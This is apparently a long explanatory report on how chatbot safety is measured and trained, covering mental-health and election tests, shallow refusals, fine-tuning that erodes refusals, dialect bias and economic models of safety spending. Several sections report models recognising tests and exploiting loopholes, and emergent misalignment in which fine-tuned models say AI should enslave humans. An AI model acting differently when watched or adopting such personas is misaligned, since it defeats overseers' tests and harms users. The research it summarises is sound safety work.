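|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers the automated grader accepted, previous GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

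These rates are small, but if they applied to the more than 900 million ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in 2026, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would report 0.07%, more than three times the true rate. A detector that missed most cases could instead underestimate the rate. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because some people would have them anyway.

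Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. In conversations involving psychosis or mania, the updated model gave undesired answers 39% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so ordinary users would see failures less often than these graders did.

Pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How much better this is than chance depends on how many answers they rated undesirable. If each expert rated half the answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If each rated only 20% undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71% would be hardly any better. Their disagreement doesn't cancel out the improvement, but it makes its exact size uncertain.

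The automated tests showed larger gains than the clinicians' ratings did. Undesired answers in the automated tests fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides in ways that impressed clinicians less. The clinicians' figures are therefore the better evidence, although OpenAI selected the cases and published the results.

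In May 2026, OpenAI published newer results for conversations in which the risk became clear gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also gave no new estimate of how many users were affected.

The May update also gave ChatGPT short notes about serious warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. The notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make the chatbot treat a harmless user as dangerous. However, users in OpenAI's tests showed no meaningful preference for ordinary conversations without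 the notes.

OpenAI has since made mental health a regular part of its testing. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both list a test called MentalHealthBench and a second test with simulated users.

Live traffic shows what people ask, but not necessarily whether the answers are right. When Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of those in the United States concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. To find out how many voters got a wrong deadline, someone would have to check the answers against each state's rules.

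### Why a good score can mislead

Testers call a test saturated when all the models get nearly full marks, because it is no longer useful for comparing them. OpenAI says it makes its mental health tests hard enough to avoid this, so models' error rates on these tests don't apply to ordinary use.

A model may also have seen a public test's questions and good answers in pretraining, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Developers can cause a similar problem by repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes one test. Han and Takahashi guarded against this by using about 60% of each set of prompts to develop their safety patch and reporting results on the rest. This shows whether the patch works on new prompts of the same kind, but not whether it works on a different kind of harm.

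Some safety tests measure general ability more than safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with general ability. A more capable model may, for example, do better on a test of truthfulness because it knows more facts. This helps users, but the company would probably have achieved it without any safety work, and the model may be just as likely as a less capable one to help with a crime.

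A more recent problem is that models can often recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

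Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts when it recognises a test and to 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, its measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

In real use, the rate is 5%. A later model that recognised every test would score 1% and look safer, although nothing had changed for its users. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards an unchanged score as a sign that alignment has worsened.

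Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that recognising it improves the model's behaviour. But testers can't rule out that effect by reading the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Making tests resemble real use should help. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal coding traffic. Replaying real chat logs, as *DelusionEval* does, may be a good equivalent for chatbots.

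### Testing the model or the product

A score also depends on which safeguards were switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several versions of the same model. Every version with OpenAI's full safeguards refused all requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, leaving the classifiers as the only effective protection.

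SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. The model went on sale on 17 November. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product before release. However, SecureBio measured the improvement with the same test that had revealed the problem, so it may not extend to other dangerous requests.

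Researchers often test chatbots through the API because a program can send thousands of questions that way, but most people use an app, where the safeguards may differ. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API and the app in 56 conversations, each 20 turns long. In one app conversation, GPT-4o calmed the user, encouraged sleep and suggested outside help. In one API conversation, a grader found "no trace of any de-escalation or help referral". But GPT-4o also fed the user's delusions in some app conversations, so these examples don't show that the app was always safer.

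Companies have used this difference to dispute tests of election answers. A study reported by the American broadcaster VOA in 2024 found 51% of chatbots' answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Meta objected that the researchers had used the API and would have got more accurate answers from its public Meta AI product.

Anthropic's similar objection to the October 2026 study of voting questions is weaker, because the nonprofit behind the study had found Claude's web and API answers comparable. Errors in the API also matter even where the app does better, because companies build their own chatbots on the API. NPR reported that Microsoft's Copilot did somewhat better than Claude, with about a quarter of its answers wrong or outdated, and ChatGPT did much better, with about a tenth. Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

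Election tests also differ in what they count. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. This is much higher than the October study's overall rate of 13.9%, but the tasks were different. A guide contains many facts, and if each guide had 12 facts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of guides would contain at least one error.

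Test results also depend on which places the test covers. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, ballot procedures and polling places vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions. A chatbot could therefore have a low national error rate and still give most voters in one county the wrong polling place.

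## What fine-tuning leaves in the model

When a chatbot declines to explain how to rob a bank, fine-tuning may have removed its ability to plan a robbery, or it may only have taught the model to decline. An ordinary safety test records a refusal in both cases. The difference matters because a suppressed behaviour can return if something later disturbs the model, such as further training. Evidence from models' internals points mostly to suppression.

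### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. But when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. The model had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its answers to harmful instructions with a refusal.

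The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 0.5 probability of beginning an answer badly and a 0.8 probability of giving a harmful answer once it has begun badly. The probability of both is 0.40. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0008. The model will do very well on a test of ordinary requests, but an answer that did begin badly would still turn out harmful 80% of the time.

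Qi and colleagues found signs of this in Llama and Google's Gemma. They measured how much the chat model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's at each token of a harmful answer, and the difference was largest over the first few tokens. They think the usual training methods encourage this pattern. The example answers that people write for training don't begin with bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. In preference training, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would say there.

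Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from a harmful start, using 256 unnatural examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. When the first 40 tokens of an answer were harmful, the original model continued harmfully in 57.0% of cases and the retrained model in 4.5%. The retrained model was only slightly less useful on ordinary tasks. The training helped less against attack text optimised by a program, which succeeded 36.5% of the time before retraining and 18.4% after.

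Later work has also extended safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of preference training. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful text more clearly as a harmful answer goes on. The signal is strongest at the markers that open the assistant's turn, so the paper proposes inserting such markers partway through an answer to bring the signal out. If this is right, the model already has the information it needs to stop, and the difficulty is getting it to use that information.

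### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers have looked for that information in the model's activations. A direction is a particular combination of activations, and the model's position along it is a single value, much like the score from the linear probes that companies use for screening. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies which found that refusal depends on one direction or a small group of them. A separate direction reflects whether the request is harmful. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal is clearest just before the answer begins.

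This separation helps explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Many firms adapt a chat model to their own work by training it on examples of that work. Cao and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

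Training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, while training on general instructions and answers usually weakened them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and 34% to 59% after light training on general or programming instructions. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% on the same kinds of data. The original Llama refused when asked how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, it began to plan the robbery, even though none of the examples approve of robbing banks. When it was given the same amount of training on maths problems instead, it still refused.

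Cao and colleagues tested whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones by training probes on the original models and applying them unchanged to the new versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before. Given one harmful and one harmless request at random, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time in every version. But just before the answer, the models' internal representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The representations had moved furthest for the requests that the models went on to answer.

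This is good though limited evidence against forgetting. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and the study doesn't establish that the drift caused the loss of refusals. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the weakened versions kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the contrast was smaller but remained.

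### Choosing the fine-tuning data

If harmless examples make a model more compliant, a company could try to remove the ones with the strongest effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the model's activations to score how much more compliant each example's answer looks than the answer the model would have given itself. They took 10,000 examples from each of two public instruction collections, Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows the share of direct harmful requests in one test that received a harmful answer.

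| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, and more than the four rival methods in the same test. But only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original level of safety, and the models trained on Dolly still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. Much of the damage must come from the remaining 80% of the data. Llama 3.1 had a harmful-response rate of 3.3% when trained on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, compared with 21.5% for 1,000 random ones. But a firm that did this would discard most of its data,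 and a low rate could also mean that the model had started refusing harmless requests.

A guard model is a poor substitute for this kind of scoring. A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest still gave harmful answers to 55.3% of the requests. This makes sense if the problem is the habit of complying rather than the content of the examples. The riskiest examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions.

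### Protecting the model during and after training

A provider that fine-tunes its models for customers can also control how the training proceeds. Because refusals depend so much on the opening of an answer, Qi and colleagues tested a training objective that resists changes to the first five tokens and leaves later ones freer to change. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the constrained version raised it only to 3.2% and produced summaries of nearly the same quality. After training on 100 deliberately harmful examples, the rate was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. Llama-2's accuracy in maths was lower with the constraint, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

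Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, report a further gain over this method. They mixed harmful examples into customer data and added a penalty on certain attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Harmful answers were 9.4 percentage points less common on average than with the constrained objective, and accuracy on the customer's task was similar. The paper contradicts itself about what happens when these heads are switched off, so the gain is better supported than the explanation for it.

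Firms that download a model someone else has fine-tuned can't control its training, but they may be able to patch it. Han and Takahashi took a safety direction from an original chat model and added it to the weights of models fine-tuned from it, without retraining them. In a family of small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by an average of 4.9 points and the patch raised it by 8.5, so the patched models scored higher than the original. In a Qwen family, the patch also improved safety, but it increased over-refusal and reduced general ability more than in the Llama family. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

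### Prejudice below the surface

Fine-tuning can leave a harmful behaviour in place even when nobody retrains the model afterwards. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Although the prompts never mentioned race, the models associated the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs and with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". In imaginary murder trials where the only evidence was one of these texts, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

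To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They used people's ratings of adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about African Americans directly, the average rating of the models' leading adjectives rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For African American English, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, which is not a significant difference. The two models probably differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if raters notice openly racist statements and have no reason to compare how a model judges two dialects.

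Newer models show the same prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts with the same content in the two dialects. All 19 rated the African American English versions less professional and their writers less hireable. The share of favourable hireability judgements was about 30 percentage points lower on average. Judgements of professional tone depend partly on how formal a text is, so the hireability result is clearer evidence of prejudice.

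Törnberg also varied the names in otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. He suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for. An audit that changed only the names would therefore miss the penalty for dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the prejudice grows when a model sees both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialects in these comparisons generally increased the bias further. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann's team, who had found much more positive stereotypes when race was explicit. But both results could be right, because Hofmann's team asked about African Americans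 and Kondapally's named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of the group without changing how they judge its speech.

Training aimed at the problem has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The gap narrowed for about half of the 12 traits measured and widened for others, and the gains were less reliable in side-by-side comparisons. Preference training may even contribute to the prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models often give lower scores to texts in African American English, and a chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect.

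### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that no one had seen in the finished chatbot. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but in reply to innocent questions it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

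The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike models that have lost their refusals, these models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests could miss the problem. The same code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code. A pretrained model without any safety training also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require safety training.

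Later experiments support the idea that the model already contains such a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small group of directions, which existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model without bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

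The misalignment seems harder to remove after training. In the persona experiments, editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. Steering its activations towards honesty as it wrote lowered the rate only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, even though the steered model did better on an honesty test than it had before that training.

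Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the possible deterioration that occurred:

score = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

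If a model deceives users in 20% of answers before the training and 60% after it, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models, Qwen and Gemma-4-31B, did best, but the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its result. Gemma averaged 0.079 but still scored 0.425 for deception. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

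Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual short test can miss a change. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions but a score of 0.18 for discrimination. They cite research in which repaired models passed standard tests and then misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues, which means the repair had only suppressed the behaviour again.

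Inspecting training data more closely won't always prevent the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, removed any sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although a person reading the data would have seen only harmless numbers.

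### Weakening over a long conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A long conversation can also contain more failures simply because it contains more answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 40 answers has about a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful answer, even if the model's behaviour never changes. To detect weakening safeguards, a tester has to give the model the same message early and late in a conversation. The five-chatbot delusion study did this and found that GPT-4o became much riskier later in the conversation.

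Shallow safety training is a plausible cause of failures in long conversations. A model trained mainly on how to begin its answer to a dangerous request may have little guidance after a hundred friendly messages in which the danger built up gradually. But the experiments by Qi and colleagues used single requests, so they don't establish this. Another possible cause is that developers train on too few long conversations, in which case better examples might be enough.

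Developers have made progress since then, and the two safer models in the delusion study didn't weaken at all. But part of OpenAI's May 2026 update gave ChatGPT notes about earlier conversations rather than changing its weights. Such notes may help the product without making the model itself any more stable.

### Whether suppression is enough for a closed product

Whether fine-tuning removes harmful knowledge or only suppresses it matters most for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. For these models, filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is more durable. The distinction arguably matters much less for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, since users can't retrain a model whose weights stay on the company's computers, and the company can screen their messages. A user who asks for bomb instructions and gets a refusal is equally safe whether the model lacks the knowledge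 or withholds it. Suppression also has an advantage, since a model that can still recognise a dangerous request can explain its refusal.

The objection is fairly strong for dangerous requests. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a probe built for the original model would still detect such requests after customers had fine-tuned the model, though they tested only open-weight models. However, customers can also fine-tune models whose weights are private. Providers such as OpenAI sell this as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the new version. Betley and colleagues produced their highest misalignment rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI has never released. A provider that offers this service would need to test each customer's version again, and the tests would need to cover more than refusals.

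Suppression works least well against harms that users encounter without trying to bypass safeguards. The penalty for African American English appeared in closed models that nobody had attacked or retrained. An employer using a chatbot to rank applicants would see nothing wrong unless someone gave it the same application in two dialects and compared the results. Similarly, a person who becomes deluded over several weeks may never send a message that a classifier would flag.

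## When profit pays for safety: the economic argument

All of these methods cost money, because they need computing power and expert staff and drive away some users whose harmless requests the chatbot refuses. A company that cares only about profit will pay for them as long as the accidents they prevent would have cost it more. How much safety this produces depends on who bears the cost of an accident, which researchers have recently begun to study with economic models.

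### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but sometimes it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then suffers a loss of reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by buying safety data, meaning examples for further training. They act in this order:

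1. The provider decides how much safety data to buy.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each firm.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone knows the earlier decisions and tries to maximise their own profit. A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost per sale with a perfectly trained chatbot, including the cost of any accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The number b scales the avoidable accident costs, k is the amount of safety data the firm buys, and n is the amount the provider buys. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data transfers to the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples are as useful as 10 of the firm's. The exponent β describes how quickly avoidable accidents become rarer as the data grows.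 If β is 1, doubling the data halves them.

### How much safety data a firm buys

Suppose for now that the provider contributes nothing. The firm then chooses k to minimise the sum of its accident costs and its data costs:

A × b ÷ k^β + λ × k

The price of one example is λ. A is the amount of profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, so it is larger for a firm that sells more. The firm should keep buying until the last example saves exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

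k = (β b A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If β = 1, A × b = 10,000 and λ = 1, the firm buys 100 examples, spending 100 on data and losing another 100 to accidents. If each accident becomes four times as expensive, A × b rises to 40,000, but the firm only doubles its purchase to 200 examples, because each further example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. Accidents become half as common, but since each is four times as expensive, their total cost to the firm doubles to 200.

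If the provider has already supplied data worth 20 of the firm's examples, the firm buys only the other 80, or 180 after the increase. The total is the same as it would be without the provider's data. If the provider has supplied more than the firm wants, the firm buys nothing.

In this formula, b includes only what an accident costs the firm. Bad advice that ruins a customer's holiday adds nothing to b if the customer never complains.

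### Why competition can raise spending on safety

An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts all of those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer moves from one agency to another. Competing firms therefore buy more safety data than they would if they were trying to maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's model, the ratio between the two amounts is

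((2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ))^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where m is the number of firms and γ is substitutability, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones. With five firms, a γ of 0.5 and a β of 1, the ratio is (3.5 ÷ 1.5)^(1/2), or 1.53. Each firm ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

This doesn't mean the firms buy too much for their customers' good. Tsoy also calculates the amount that would maximise market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases. Cheaper accidents benefit consumers by lowering prices. The table applies the formulas to markets of three sizes, with the amount that maximises industry profit for two firms set to 100.

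| Number of firms | Best for industry profit | What each firm chooses | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 115.5 | 132.3 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 38.5 | 76.9 | 74.5 |

With five firms, the apparent excess of 53% is still slightly less than consumers and firms together would want. The table also shows that chatbots are less safe when more firms compete, because each firm sells less and so has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of its safety data.

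### Why the provider does too little

Each example the provider buys helps every firm, so it is often cheapest for the provider to improve safety. But the provider profits from doing so only through the access fee. A safer model is worth more to the firms, and the provider's bargaining power, φ, is the share of that extra value it can capture by raising the fee.

Suppose there are five firms, a ρ of 0.5, and a price of 8 for a firm's example and 1 for the provider's. If the provider buys 400 examples, each firm can buy 20 fewer. The firms save 5 × 20 × 8 = 800 for an outlay of 400, and no other amount would leave the group better off. With a φ of 0.5 and subscription fees, however, the provider receives only half of the 800. It would spend 400 to earn 400. It does better to buy 100 examples, which save the firms 400 and earn the provider 200. The provider therefore chooses a quarter of the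 coordinated amount. In general, the fraction is

φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)) = 0.5² = 0.25

The firms would pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee alone, after the provider has bought its data. Fees per token make the problem worse because they raise the firm's cost of every sale and so reduce its sales. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the provider's share of the coordinated amount falls to about 18%.

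This doesn't necessarily harm users. As long as the firms also buy safety data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so the chatbots are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. A rule forcing the provider to buy 400 examples would therefore save the industry money without making any chatbot safer.

The shortfall affects users when the provider's data is so cheap, or its customers so numerous, that the firms buy none themselves, because the provider's choice then determines how safe the chatbots are. With five firms and the same values for the other quantities, the formulas give about 22% less safety data than would maximise market welfare.

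### Harm that nobody in the model pays for

Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds the part of this harm for which the firm pays no fine. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. Suppose an accident costs consumers three times as much as it costs the firm, and safety data could prevent all of this harm. Each firm in the five-firm market would then have only about 52% of the safety data that would be best for everyone, instead of 97%.

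Counting this harm doesn't always raise the best amount of safety data. Making a chatbot safer also makes it cheaper, which increases sales. If some accidents are unavoidable, more sales lead to more of them, and Tsoy shows that this increase could outweigh the benefit of preventing the avoidable ones.

In the base case, the provider is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them. That assumption fits a firm that builds on someone else's model better than it fits ChatGPT or Claude, which their providers run themselves. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and the amount of safety data stays the same. Adding new liability to the existing liability increases investment if safety data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it mainly makes the chatbot less profitable and can reduce investment.

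The base case also has no rival providers. Another appendix suggests that rivals would lower access fees without changing investment, as long as firms find it costly to switch providers. If switching were free, competition would push the providers' profits to zero.

The model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers minor accidents that become steadily rarer with more data, and a disaster that has never happened provides no such data. The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, although over-refusal shows that it can. Finally, the model is theoretical, so its percentages illustrate how the incentives work and do not estimate what any real company spends.

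### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment, though a very strict one might lead firms to give up the chatbot. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has a less reassuring result. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm then adapts it to a particular use. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue in a proportion agreed in advance.

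In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The developer can then add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.240, and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer gets 0.245 for no effort, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

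The loss can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, potentially by almost a quarter. Without the rule, a developer that did less safety work would have a less safe product and lower revenue. The rule removes most of that penalty, because the specialist has to make up the difference. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

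Safety rules that apply to both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5, spends 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither company would do this on its own, because it would bear the whole cost of its extra effort but receive only half of the resulting revenue. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

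Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer's cost formula and to the lack of competition between specialist firms. Another explanation is that firms in Tsoy's model already fill any gaps the provider leaves, so a weak rule gives the provider no new reason to do less. In Laufer's model, the specialist fills those gaps only when the law requires it. Neither assumption holds for every safeguard. A shop can screen its customers' messages, but it can't filter the pretraining data of a model it rents, even if a rule required it to.

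### Reputation and new competitors

In Tsoy's model, the cost of an accident, including any loss of reputation, is the same for every deploying firm. In practice, famous companies attract more attention. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) ask what happens if an established company must be safer than a newcomer to avoid a scandal. Each company divides its training data between performance and safety, which conflict to some degree. Customers choose the model that performs best.

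The established company has to use more of its data for safety, which lowers its performance. A newcomer with a looser standard can match it with less data, and needs only a finite amount even if the established company has an unlimited supply. If performance improves with data at a rate taken from research on language models, the amount the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the established company's data. Over a middle range it grows more slowly, so when the established company's data increases 16-fold, the newcomer's requirement increases only 8-fold. Beyond that range, the requirement stops growing.

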